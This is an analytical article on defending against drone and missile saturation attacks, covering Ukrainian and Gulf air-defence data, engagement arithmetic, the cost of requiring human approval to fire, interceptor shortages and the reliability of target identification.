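# Automated interception of drone and missile saturation attacks

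## What a saturation attack is and how air defence works

In a saturation attack, more drones or missiles arrive together than the defence can engage in the time it has. Air defence is the work of finding such attackers and destroying or diverting them before they reach their targets. Its capacity has always been limited, because a radar can guide only so many missiles at once, a gun can point in only one direction at a time, and a crew can read and approve only so many shots a minute. Naval planners worried about this limit during the Cold War, when they expected volleys of anti-ship missiles. Since 2022, Russia's war on Ukraine has made it a nightly concern for cities. Software can pick targets and fire faster than people can approve shots, so saturation has become the usual argument for letting software fire without waiting for approval. The strength of that argument depends on what an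 attack consists of and which steps in stopping it take the most time.

### One night over Ukraine

The Russian attack of 4 to 5 December 2026 had most of the usual elements of a saturation attack. It began at 18:30, according to *Росія атакувала Україну ракетами та 123 дронами* (Алєксєєв, 2026). The Ukrainian Air Force reported ballistic missiles from the Bryansk and Kursk regions, 25 Kh-101 cruise missiles from aircraft over the Vologda region, and 123 drones from several directions (24 Канал, *Росія запускала по Україні балістику, 25 ракет і понад 120 БпЛА*, 2026). Jet engines powered 105 of the drones. Some of the 123 were decoys, which are cheap drones that draw fire or attention away from armed ones.

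Ballistic missiles caused loud explosions in central Kyiv at about 21:22. Phone alerts had reached residents one minute earlier, and the sirens sounded only afterwards, according to Inquisitr's *Zelenskyy says Russian missile and drone attack killed at least 4* (2026), which drew its timeline from the Kyiv Independent. Drones followed within half an hour, and there were more explosions at 3:45 and 5:00. At 10:00 the next morning, more than 15 hours after the attack began, about five drones were still flying over Ukraine.

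The defenders shot down or jammed all 25 cruise missiles and 92 of the drones. The Air Force recorded hits at 36 places and falling debris at eight. An unspecified number of ballistic missiles struck Kyiv and Kaniv, a town with a large hydroelectric dam. Reuters' *Four killed by Russian attacks on Ukraine, key dam targeted* (2026) reports that President Zelenskyy said they got through because Ukraine lacked the interceptor missiles to stop them, and that four people were killed. ABC News' *Russia pummels Kyiv with ballistic missiles, killing 2 and wounding 17* (2026) reports that Russia's Defence Ministry said it had targeted the arms industry, transport and energy.

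Ukraine cannot count on stopping every cruise missile. According to NV's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026), defenders stopped 23 of 36 in an attack that the Air Force reported on 1 December. If the ballistic missiles got through because the defenders had nothing to fire at them, a faster decision to fire would not have helped. An attack can beat a defence by moving faster than it can respond or by using up its interceptors. Faster decisions do not replace used interceptors, though better decisions can make the supply last longer.

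### The attackers

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies to its target and explodes. The Iranian Shahed and its Russian version, the Geran, are the common types. A cruise missile is in effect a small, fast jet aircraft with a warhead, and usually flies low. A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor briefly, coasts along a high arc and comes down steeply at several times the speed of sound. The figures below are rounded, and the costs are outside estimates that vary considerably.

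| Attacker | Speed | Usual height | Time to cover 300 km | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven attack drone (Shahed-136, Geran-2) | about 180 km/h | under 100 m to about 3 km | about 100 minutes | tens of thousands of dollars |
| Jet-powered attack drone | 300 to 500 km/h | up to several km | 36 to 60 minutes | more than the propeller type |
| Decoy (Gerbera, Parodiya) | similar to the propeller type or slower | similar | 100 minutes or more | about $10,000 or less |
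| Cruise missile (Kh-101) | 700 to 900 km/h | often under 100 m | 20 to 26 minutes | $1 million to over $10 million |
| Ballistic missile (Iskander-M) | up to about 7,000 km/h | peak near 50 km | about 4 minutes | $2 million to $3 million |

A defence gets at most the weapon's flight time as warning, and usually less, because the earth's curvature hides distant targets from ground radar. The distance in kilometres at which a ground radar can first see a target is roughly 4.1 × (√*a* + √*t*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *t* the height of the target, both in metres. A radar on a 10-metre mast first sees a cruise missile flying at 50 metres when it is about 42 kilometres away. At 800 km/h, the missile covers that distance in a little over three minutes. The same radar could in principle see a drone at 3,000 metres from about 240 kilometres, which leaves well over an hour. To detect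 low targets earlier, defenders link many radars or put one in an aircraft.

These categories overlap. The Air Force's list of ballistic missiles for the December night includes the S-400, an air-defence missile that Russia also fires at the ground, and the Zircon, which Russia presents as a hypersonic cruise missile. Decoys are mainly meant to distract, exhaust and film the defence, but Anokhin (2026) noted in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, that some carry a small warhead. He also found that a growing share of drones have cameras and radio modems, which let an operator change the route in flight, so a defence can no longer assume that a drone will hold its course.

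### The layers that meet them

Drones and missiles differ so much in speed and price that no single weapon suits them all. A layered defence combines several kinds of weapon, covering different ranges and altitudes, so that if a target gets past one, the next can try to shoot it down.

Electronic jamming drowns out the satellite signals a drone navigates by, so the drone drifts off course. Jamming uses no ammunition, but Anokhin reports that newer Russian drones carry 16-element antennas that resist it. Guns range from the machine guns that Ukraine's mobile fire groups use on pickup trucks to radar-directed cannon. Their shots are cheap but reach a few kilometres at most. Interceptor drones are small and cheap, and they destroy other drones by colliding with them or with a small charge.

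Short-range missiles protect a single site or town against drones, cruise missiles and aircraft out to perhaps 15 kilometres. Long-range missiles, such as those of the American Patriot system, can reach aircraft more than 100 kilometres away. Some can also stop ballistic missiles, though over a much smaller area. The newest Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million. Fighters and helicopters can fly to the attackers, but there are few of them and each chase takes time. Lasers burn through a drone's skin and cost almost nothing per shot, but they must hold the beam on one target for seconds, and cloud and smoke weaken the beam.

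Suppose 100 drones attack a defence with three layers, and each layer stops 70% of the drones that reach it. Thirty drones get past the first layer, nine past the second and about three past the third. If saturation leaves each layer time for only 20 shots, one per drone, with the same 70% chance of a hit, each layer destroys 14 drones and 58 get through. Even without saturation, real layers do worse than the first calculation suggests, because they often depend on the same radars and so fail together.

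### The steps of an engagement

Whatever the weapon, an engagement goes through the same steps.

1. Detect: a radar, a microphone, a camera or a satellite picks up an object.
2. Track: software joins successive detections into a track, the record of one object's position, speed, heading and assumed identity.
3. Identify: a person or a program decides whether the object is hostile, friendly or neutral. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question and answer, can confirm a friendly aircraft but cannot prove a silent one hostile.
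4. Rank: threat evaluation puts the tracks in order of how dangerous and how urgent they are.
5. Assign: weapon assignment settles which weapon fires at which track, and when. It depends on the kill probability, the chance that one shot by a given weapon destroys a given target.
6. Authorise: a person approves the shot, or a rule that people set beforehand permits it.
7. Fire: the weapon shoots and, if it is a guided one, steers to the target.
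8. Check the result: sensors show whether the target is still flying. If it is, and time remains, the sequence returns to assignment.

A leaker is an attacker that gets through the whole defence. All eight steps share the engagement window, which runs from the first moment a target can be fired at to the last moment a shot still helps. Identification and ranking can begin before the window opens if a radar sees the target early enough. Against a propeller-driven drone, there is often time to identify and rank it early and to fire several shots. Against a ballistic missile, the whole sequence may have to fit into a minute or two while the defence processes dozens of other tracks.

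A person can be involved in any of these steps. A soldier with a machine gun on a truck does nearly all of them by eye. In a modern missile battery, software does most of the tracking, ranking and assigning, while people concentrate on identification and permission to fire. The two main forms of human control differ at the sixth step.

In a human-authorised engagement, the system proposes a target and fires only after a person approves it. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, for example, the computer ranks the tracks and recommends a shot, but an operator must order the launch. In an operator-supervised engagement, the system selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Automatic mode is a setting in which a system carries out such engagements within preset limits. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that many navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles,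 has this mode. It searches, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself, and a sailor at a console can order it to hold fire.

If a distracted or overloaded operator does nothing, a system that needs human authorisation will not fire and may let a drone or missile through, while a system under human supervision will fire, perhaps at the wrong aircraft. Requiring authorisation does not guarantee much judgement, because an operator with five seconds to approve a shot at a track that software has already marked hostile may have little else to go on.

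### How many attackers, and who counts them

By Anokhin's count, Russia launched 54,538 Shahed-type drones, including decoys, at Ukraine in 2025. The monthly figure was 2,629 in January, fell to 2,422 in April, peaked at 6,297 in July and was 5,131 in December. Ukrainian officials began to publish an approximate number of armed drones only on 8 September 2025. In the last quarter of that year, about 60% of the drones were armed and 40% were decoys. The share of decoys changes with the size of the raid. When Russia launched 653 drones on 5 to 6 December 2025, more than half were decoys.

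Drone volumes rose further in 2026, but unevenly. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) records 2,500 launches in the week of 11 to 17 May, followed by a decline, and then a rise in jet-powered drones from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July. For November, the latest full month, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 drones, about 44% of them jet-powered, with between 96 and 707 in a night. This count covers only night attacks but is still 18% above Anokhin's total for November 2025. The defence stopped about 82% of the drones counted. Ukraine also launches drones at Russia, whose Defence Ministry said it destroyed 15,848 of them that month.

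Bigger raids do not have higher hit rates. Anokhin found that 25 of 519 drones (under 5%) hit something on 26 to 27 December 2025, while the share reached 40 or 50% on some days with 100 to 200 drones. This is partly because many of the more successful strikes fall near the front or the border, where flights are short. Large raids also go deeper and include more decoys. He thinks their more important purpose is to exhaust the defence so that the far more expensive missiles get through, an effect that drone hit rates do not measure.

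Nearly all these numbers come from the Ukrainian Air Force and General Staff, and independent analysts mostly add them up. Ukraine has reasons to report a high success rate to its public and a shortage to its allies, and outsiders can check only part of the record. Some of the figures are inconsistent. On the December night, only 18 of the 123 drones had no jet engine, but 19 of the 92 drones reported stopped had none. Owl Insight's missile totals for November list at least 159 launched and at least 194 destroyed. In Anokhin's monthly figures, hits and interceptions always sum exactly to launches, so a drone that crashed on its own must be counted as a hit or an interception.

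The counts also cover only part of what arrives. In the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,900 long-range drones and dropped more than 1,600 aerial bombs, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The drone totals exclude the bombs and the short-range drones near the front. The nightly tally combines drones that gunners shot down with drones that jamming sent astray, and omits how many shots the defence fired. It also doesn't show whether a drone got through because no radar detected it, because the crew that saw it had nothing left to fire, or because approval to fire came ten seconds late.

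## Calculating when human approval lets attackers through

Saturation attacks provide the strongest case for machine-speed engagement, in which software selects targets and fires without waiting for a person to approve each shot. Oleksandr Saienko, a Ukrainian colonel and former brigade commander, gave the core of the argument in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. Against a target flying at 500 to 700 km/h, he said, a delay of several dozen seconds may make interception impossible, and operators will get less and less time until automation becomes a requirement. In full, the argument has four premises:

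1. The attackers come too fast, and too many at once, for a person to approve each shot.
2. They are uncrewed, so destroying one kills nobody on board.
3. The defenders know which place they are protecting, so the software need only fire at what is heading there.
4. If nobody fires, the attackers will certainly do harm.

If all this is true, waiting for human approval can get people killed, while firing early risks very little. Few other uses of autonomous weapons have such a favorable balance of risks. Software that hunts soldiers through a town, for example, targets people and operates among civilians.

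Each premise needs some qualification. A drone carries nobody, but a radar track is only presumed to be a drone, and projectiles fired at it fall back to the ground. *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that this limits the use of C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx gun, in populated areas. A warship or an air base is a known place to defend, but Ukraine has to defend a whole country. A large raid is almost certain to cause harm, but a single track is much less certain to, because it may be a decoy. Gulf News' *UAE air defences destroy 6 ballistic missiles and 125 Iranian drones* reports that 13 of the first 196 ballistic missiles the United Arab Emirates (UAE) detected in the 2026 war with Iran fell into the sea.

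The premise about time is the easiest to test, because it comes down to arithmetic.

### Counting the shots

The engagement window is the distance over which the defence can engage the target, divided by the target's speed. The number of shots follows from it:

shots = (engagement window ÷ time per engagement) × number of weapons that can fire at once

Suppose a defence can engage targets over a distance of 20 km, and each engagement takes 40 seconds with human approval and 25 seconds without it. These numbers and the results calculated from them below are illustrative. Real engagement times vary with the weapon and the range, and armed forces rarely publish them.

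| Attacker | Speed | Engagement window | Shots per weapon with approval | Shots per weapon without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 50 m/s (180 km/h) | 400 s | 10 | 16 |
| Jet drone | 100 m/s (360 km/h) | 200 s | 5 | 8 |
| Missile | 300 m/s (1,080 km/h) | 67 s | 1 | 2 |

The results are rounded down because a weapon cannot fire part of a shot. If a missile is 90 seconds away, as in one Pentagon scenario, each weapon gets two shots with approval and three without. A ballistic missile coming down at 1,900 m/s crosses the 20 km in about ten seconds, which is too short for even one engagement, with or without approval. Against such a target, the defence has to complete most of the steps of an engagement, including approval, before those ten seconds begin.

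Now suppose 30 slow drones arrive together, the defence has two weapons, and the kill probability is 0.8. If a human must approve every shot, the defence fires 20 shots and destroys 16 drones on average, so 14 get through. Without approval, it has time for 32 shots. On average, the first 30 destroy 24 drones and the last two destroy 1.6 of the remaining six, so about 4.4 get through. Requiring approval here lets almost ten more drones through.

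If the defence has only 20 interceptors, however, it fires 20 shots at either pace and 14 drones get through, so firing faster doesn't help.

Removing human approval also gains almost nothing when the raid is small, because 20 approved shots can destroy about 16 drones. Above 16, each extra drone adds to the number that approval lets through, until the raid reaches about 26 drones, the most that the 32 shots possible without approval can destroy. For any larger raid, approval lets through 9.6 more drones.

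Whether human approval lets attackers through depends on how many drones reach one defended place together, which national totals don't show. The 123 drones of the December night were over Ukraine for more than 15 hours, an average of about eight an hour across the whole country. In the example, a single weapon could fire 90 approved shots an hour. Approval becomes a bottleneck only where the attacker has bunched the drones, as a competent attacker tries to do.

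### The salvo equations

Naval analysts have a standard model for this kind of problem. Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer who taught operations research, presented it in its best-known form. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, used it to compare the worth of different warship designs. In its simplest form, the number of ships that fleet A loses to one salvo from fleet B is:

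ships lost = (βB − yA) ÷ w

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of ships on each side, β is the number of well-aimed missiles each attacking ship fires, *y* is the number of missiles each defending ship can stop, and *w* is the number of hits needed to put a ship out of action. The result cannot fall below zero or exceed *A*.

Approval time and the number of interceptors on board both affect *y*. Suppose four ships fire eight missiles each at three defending ships, and two hits disable a ship. If each defender can stop ten missiles, two of the 32 get through and disable one ship. If slower approval cuts the number each can stop to eight, eight missiles get through and disable all three. The equation subtracts the defence from the attack, so a small loss of defensive power can change very little or decide the battle, depending on how close the two were beforehand.

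Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, condensed the model into laws of salvo warfare (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991). One law is that salvos are separate pulses of combat power. Older models treated battle as continuous attrition, in which a defence that is slightly too slow takes slightly more losses each hour. In a salvo, a defender that runs out of time takes all the remaining hits at once.

### Approving a group of targets at once

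The 40-second figure depends on a person approving shots one at a time while the weapon sits idle. One person can instead look at 30 drones coming in along the same route and approve firing at all of them together.

If that single approval takes 15 seconds, 385 seconds of the window remain. At 25 seconds per engagement, each weapon fires 15 shots, and about six drones get through instead of 14. That is more than four-fifths of the improvement full automation would bring. Against the missile in the first table, one 15-second approval still leaves time for two shots, the same number as with no approval.

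A crew can also approve the next target while the weapon is still engaging the previous one, or bring in another weapon. The table compares these changes for the same 30 slow drones.

| Arrangement | Shots | Average leakers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each shot, two weapons | 20 | 14 |
| One operator approves the next target while the weapons are busy | 25 | 10 |
| One approval for the whole group, with two seconds spent on each track | 26 | 9.2 |
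| One 15-second approval for the whole group | 30 | 6 |
| Approval for each shot, three weapons | 30 | 6 |
| No approval, two weapons | 32 | 4.4 |
| Only 20 interceptors, with or without approval | 20 | 14 |

If radar detects the drones early enough, the operator can approve intercepting the group before the engagement window opens, so approval takes no time from the engagement. This is often possible with slow drones but may not be with jet drones launched from close by.

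Group approval saves time by giving each target less attention. An operator who approves 30 tracks in fifteen seconds has half a second for each, and if one of them is a friendly aircraft, the approval covers it too. If the operator approves everything that enters a certain area in the next ten minutes, rather than engagements of 30 listed tracks, they have in effect switched on an automatic mode. Many of the practical options fall between these two, and they differ in how many targets an approval covers, how long it lasts and whether it extends to tracks that appear later.

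### Where crews lose time

Jet drones have left crews less time to react. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut the time Ukraine's mobile fire groups have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, which is too short to ask a distant headquarters for permission and get an answer.

But speed alone does not explain so large a fall. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) describes models with top speeds of 370 to 600 km/h, about two to three times that of the slow drone in the example. Over the same distance, this would reduce a minute to between 18 and 30 seconds. For the time to fall to six seconds, the crew must also be noticing the drone when it is much closer. Jet drones also burn too much fuel to keep up their top speed on long flights. Ukrainska Pravda's sources say that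 they then slow to about the pace of ordinary Shaheds, and that Russia therefore often uses them against cities near the front.

Late detection was already a problem with slower drones. In Frontliner's *The fight against Shaheds*, the commander of a mobile fire group complains that his men lack a well-coordinated detection and warning system. By the time they hear a drone, it is already inside their firing zone or will leave it within seconds. Removing an approval step would not help a crew that learns of its target so late.

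Pilots of interceptor drones describe a similar problem. A commander in one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units, who goes by the call sign Phoenix, told Air Force Times that his unit needs better radar most. The pilots fly mostly by hand, and he said the AI features sometimes do not work. Many of the interceptors are also too slow against jet drones. Oleksii Kolesnyk, director of the Ukrainian firm Reactive Drones, told Euromaidan Press that guidance, tracking and the final approach all reach technical limits at such speeds. Surface-to-air missiles can engage jet drones as they would any other target.

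There is some direct evidence that needing permission to fire can prevent interceptions. Taras Chmut of the Come Back Alive foundation, which equips Ukrainian units, has said that air-defence crews on the ground sometimes do not get clearance to shoot at Shaheds, according to Euromaidan Press' *There are no good hands anymore*. But this is refusal rather than delay, and if commanders withhold clearance because friendly aircraft are nearby, a well-configured automatic mode would have to hold fire too.

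The kill probability of 0.8 may also be too high. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or roughly one for every four flights. President Zelenskyy had earlier given an average success rate of over 60%. The two figures may measure different things, since some flights presumably never found a target. With a kill probability of 0.25, 25 of the 30 drones in the example get through with human approval and 22 without it. Removing approval therefore stops three more drones instead of almost ten, because most of the extra shots miss.

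Automation could help more by reducing the number of operators needed than by speeding up each shot. Ukrainska Pravda notes that interceptors with more autonomy would need fewer operators at the same time. *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes an earlier race to find people to crew the interception teams. Suppose software flew the interceptors, so the same crew could run four weapons instead of two while still approving every shot. The defence would have time for 40 shots and would need only about 38 on average to stop all 30 drones. It would do better than two fully automatic weapons.

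### When interceptors run out

The war between Iran and the US-led coalition, which began on 28 February 2026, tested the other limit in the example. CSIS reported that Iranian forces launched over 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days, and that their rate of fire had fallen by more than 80% a week later. The defenders relied mainly on Patriot to stop ballistic missiles, and on THAAD, an American system that intercepts them at higher altitudes. CSIS found no good substitute for these systems or for the US Navy's Standard Missiles.

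US inventories are secret, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents and official statements. In April, it estimated that the US had 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war and used 1,060 to 1,430 in the first 39 days, according to figures listed in Small Wars Journal. The manufacturer was making about 600 a year, roughly half of them for other countries, so US forces fired around two years' worth of its total output in that time.

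By late July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, the institute estimated that 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors and 234 to 278 of 452 THAAD interceptors remained (Korte 2026, *Stars and Stripes*). At the rate of use in the first 39 days, the remaining Patriots would last three to four weeks. The US ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, said the supply was adequate. A week later, a US official called crucial missile stockpiles "extremely low" (ABC News 2026), and Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, still described a few types as critically short in November.

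Some Gulf states were closer to running out. JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes US military ties with Israel, cited estimates that Bahrain had used up to 87% of its Patriot missiles, the UAE and Kuwait about 75%, and Qatar about 40%.

Despite the shortages, governments reported high interception rates. The UAE officially reported intercepting 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles up to the ceasefire of 8 April, according to the Elrom Center, a research centre at Tel Aviv University. Israel's military said on 22 March that it had stopped about 92% of more than 400 ballistic missiles (Arab News, *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, and the rates depend on what governments count. Janes, the defence publisher, pointed out that the UAE's claimed rate for the first day was 100% if its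 crews had deliberately ignored the five missiles that fell into the sea.

In the UAE, drones got through more often than the faster ballistic missiles, which suggests that shortage of time was not the main weakness. By early March, 71 of 1,072 drones (6.6%) had fallen inside the country, compared with two of 196 ballistic missiles (1%). One likely reason is that the coalition had good weapons against missiles but too few cheap ones against drones. CSIS says that US and Gulf forces had to use helicopters, aircraft guns and air-to-air missiles costing about $1 million each. Israel had the opposite result in the June 2025 war, stopping 99% of the drones and 86% of the missiles, according to Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*. Those drones had to fly more than 1,000 km, which gave the defenders hours to intercept them. None of these governments has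 said how many attackers got through because approval came too late.

When interceptors are scarce, holding fire becomes as important as firing quickly. The New Arab describes reports in late March that Israel had begun saving its long-range Arrow interceptors and relying more on shorter-range systems. JINSA cites reports that Israel's military let some ballistic missiles through to save interceptors. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a guest commentary, says that Ukrainian advisers in the region were astonished at how thoughtlessly coalition forces fired. It describes 10 or 11 interceptors fired at one missile and eight Patriots at one drone, and links such waste to the radars that Iran had damaged. A system that fired faster with the same poor radar data would run out of interceptors sooner.

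Cost makes the shortage worse. A Patriot interceptor costs about 80 times as much as a $50,000 Shahed. With a kill probability of 0.8, each drone destroyed this way costs $5 million, the price of 100 Shaheds. Interceptor drones cost less than the Shaheds they destroy. They are $3,000 to $5,000 each and need about four flights per kill, so each kill costs roughly $13,000 to $21,000. Guns are also cheap. According to estimates in RUSI's commentary, the coalition fired about 509,500 gun rounds in 16 days for around $25 million, while it spent at least $19 billion on interceptor missiles.

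The value of the target matters as well as the price of the drone, since a $50,000 drone can destroy a transformer or radar worth many times more. CSIS considers firing a $1 million missile better than letting the drone through, but not a long-term solution. A defence that does this every night will run out of missiles long before the attacker runs out of drones.

When the stock of interceptors is the limit, deciding carefully which drones to shoot can stop more of the armed ones. Suppose that 12 of the 30 drones are decoys and the defence has 20 interceptors. If it fires at whatever comes first, it destroys 16 drones, about six of them decoys, and about eight armed drones get through. If the crew can identify the decoys before the window opens and avoid firing at them, only about two armed drones get through.

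## Identifying what is in the sky before firing

A crew has to know what each track is to save its interceptors for armed drones and avoid shooting down a friendly pilot. *AJP-3.3.5*, NATO's doctrine for controlling airspace, calls for an identification reliable enough to base a decision to fire on. An aircraft can identify itself, sensors can recognise it, or its path can match a plan the defenders already hold. Most of this evidence is better at showing that an aircraft is friendly or civil than that it is hostile.

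### Evidence about a track

| Evidence | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A valid coded reply marks a friendly aircraft | Silence can also mean a faulty transponder, an old code or jamming |
| Civil transponder | The identity and height that the aircraft reports | The pilot can switch it off, and a transmitter can send false data |
| Flight plan or air corridor | Somebody expected an aircraft there | Flights divert or run late, and an attacker can follow a corridor |
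| Speed and height | Some types are impossible: no airliner dives at 1,900 m/s | A Shahed flies about as fast as a light aircraft |
| Radar signature | The type of engine or airframe | Different aircraft share engines, small drones resemble birds, and decoys imitate armed drones |
| Sound | The type of engine | Wind and traffic drown it out, and the range is short |
| Camera with image recognition | The shape of the object | Darkness, cloud and distance hide it, and a good decoy has the right shape |
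| Report from another unit | An identity that someone with a better view has established | It can arrive late or attach to the wrong track |

The IFF antenna points the same way as the radar, so the defence can match a reply from an aircraft's transponder to the object the radar has found. According to Asia Times, the code changed once a day in Mode 4, the older encrypted version, and changes every few seconds in its replacement, Mode 5. Crews loaded Mode 4 keys by hand from printed sheets, and an aircraft still carrying the previous day's key could not answer correctly. Several pilots told the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that they had switched off their transponders over Vietnam because a reply could reveal their position (*Who Goes There*, 1993).

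Mode 5 lets a weapon system send a final interrogation just before it fires, and even a transponder on standby will reply. In 2014, *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that neither Patriot nor Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system, could yet make full use of this interrogation. NATO allows it only as a final safeguard against friendly fire, and crews must not use it to decide that a track is hostile.

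Airliners carry unencrypted transponders, and many also broadcast their identity, position and speed twice a second, as *Classi-Fly* (2019) explains. However, *Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* (2022) warns that attackers can fake these broadcasts. Small civil drones have a similar system, Remote ID, but it can't identify a drone whose owner has disabled the system.

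Radar can recognise some aircraft that send no signal, because the spinning blades of a jet engine shift the frequency of the echo in a pattern specific to that engine model. The pattern doesn't always identify the aircraft, since different aircraft can use the same engine, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The method also works only from certain angles. Small, slow drones can look like birds on radar, according to *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026), so a filter that removes birds may also remove drones.

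A correct identification can end up on the wrong object because the defence system stores it with the radar track. If a friendly jet and an attack drone pass so close together that the radar detects only one echo, the software has to estimate which is which when they separate. If the estimate is wrong, the drone is labelled "friendly" and the jet "hostile", and every later step relies on those labels.

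### Turning evidence into "hostile"

A simple rule might label a track hostile if it gives no valid IFF reply, broadcasts no civil identity, flies outside every corridor and is heading for a defended place. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, gives each track a score, and the defenders choose the score above which a track counts as hostile. With either method, stricter conditions for labelling a track hostile protect more innocent aircraft but let more attackers through.

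In the 1991 Gulf War, US commanders forbade Patriot batteries to fire at aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment found that no ground-based defence shot down a friendly aircraft, although many friendly aircraft strayed into the army's defence zones. Patriot also contributed almost nothing to the defence against aircraft. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down allied jets.

Armed forces rarely publish the error rates of their classifiers, but *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) reports some, based on nine-second sound recordings from Zvook, a Ukrainian maker of acoustic sensors. Mixing background noise into the training recordings raised the share of test clips containing a small drone that one classifier detected from 45% to 77%, but lowered the share of its alarms that were correct from 87% to 74%.

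Classifiers also get worse when conditions change. Zvook's existing model caught 94% of the drone clips in a winter set from field tests and combat zones, but only 60% in a spring set from new combat-zone locations. The best new model fell from 97% to 74%. These results are for small drones near the front, and the larger, louder Shahed may be easier to hear.

### The same classifier in war and peace

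Suppose a classifier marks 98% of attackers as hostile, but also 0.5% of everything else. Its usefulness depends on the mix of attackers and other objects in the sky.

| | War night | Peacetime day |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 300 | 1 |
| Other tracks | 200 | 5,000 |
| Attackers marked hostile | 294 | about 1 |
| Other tracks marked hostile | 1 | 25 |
| Chance that a marked track is an attacker | 99.7% | just under 4% |

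The last row comes from Bayes' rule:

chance = *sA* ÷ (*sA* + *fN*)

Here *A* is the number of attackers, *N* the number of other tracks, *s* the share of attackers the classifier marks, and *f* the share of other tracks it marks. In peacetime, *N* is so large that even a tiny *f* produces more false alarms than there are attackers.

A weapon that fired at everything this classifier marked would engage 294 attackers and one innocent track on the war night. A government under attack might accept that, depending on what the innocent track was. In peacetime, the same weapon would fire at 25 innocent tracks to stop one attacker, which no government could accept. The Office of Technology Assessment applied the same reasoning to IFF. Where US forces control the sky, an unidentified aircraft is probably friendly, so its failure to answer is a poor reason to fire.

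Human review is also easiest in peacetime, when the classifier is least reliable. The classifier then marks about 26 tracks a day, roughly one an hour, which leaves time to call the pilot or send a fighter to look. On the war night, reviewers would have to check 295 marked tracks to find one mistake, and they might well miss it after approving a few hundred correct ones.

In the first hours of a war, attackers and civil flights can be in the air together. With 50 attackers and 5,000 civil flights, the classifier marks 49 of the attackers and 25 of the civil flights as hostile, so about a third of the marked tracks are civilian. This is also when crews most expect an attack, and they have shot down airliners in such conditions.

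The war-night result also depends on the false-alarm rate staying at 0.5%. That rate could be much higher if the defenders fly drones that resemble the attacker's. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) cites false-alarm rates of 8 to 15% for acoustic detectors in realistic surroundings. At those rates, the classifier would wrongly flag 16 to 30 of the 200 other tracks.

If the defence fires only when two independent tests of this quality agree, peacetime false alarms fall from 25 a day to one every eight days, but the defence misses 12 attackers on the war night instead of six. False alarms fall by less if the tests share a weakness, as speed and radar signature do when the same radar measures both.

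### Reducing the number of innocent tracks

Defenders can also make identification easier by closing their airspace to civil flights. Ukraine did this when Russia invaded in February 2022, so its crews do not have to distinguish drones from airliners. In the peacetime example, a closure that cut the other tracks from 5,000 to 50 would reduce false alarms to one every four days with the same classifier.

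Closing airspace is expensive, and it takes effect only once the aircraft already flying have landed or left. Even then, the defenders' own fighters, helicopters and interceptor drones remain in the air. Where civil flights continue, NATO's sample risk table allows no risk to civil aviation from any military system, in any circumstances.

Defenders can protect their own aircraft by reserving some zones of the sky for missiles. Friendly aircraft cross these zones only through corridors where the missiles do not fire, and defenders treat anything else that enters as hostile. An enemy can find the corridors by watching the traffic, so defenders have to move them often, and a pilot with an old map may then fly into a missile zone. NATO suggests keeping small friendly drones below a set height or on fixed low routes, which helps crews tell them from hostile ones. Crews can still use such rules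 when jamming disables radar and radio, but the rules show only where friendly aircraft are supposed to be.

Sharing information also makes identification easier. A radar plane may have tracked an approaching aircraft since it took off from an enemy airfield, while the missile battery in its path has tracked it for only ten seconds. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, good identification depends on combining data from all sensors into one shared picture. The doctrine also calls for "great caution" with autonomous combat identification because of the danger of friendly fire.

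Shared air pictures have their own weaknesses. In tests that DOT&E reported, some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities over Link 16, the main US and NATO data link, because they used different versions of the message standard. Even a working network will spread a wrong label to every battery, and operators who see that label on several screens may take it as confirmed, although it all comes from one mistake.

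### Ukraine's acoustic network

Sky Fortress, a Ukrainian network of microphones, detects drones that fly too low for radar. Each microphone sits in a small dish on a tower or pole, and software combines the signals to locate the drone. *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (Defense One, 2024) put the network at almost 10,000 sensors in July 2024. *A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Kaszeta, 2026) gives an unconfirmed figure of 14,000 to 15,000.

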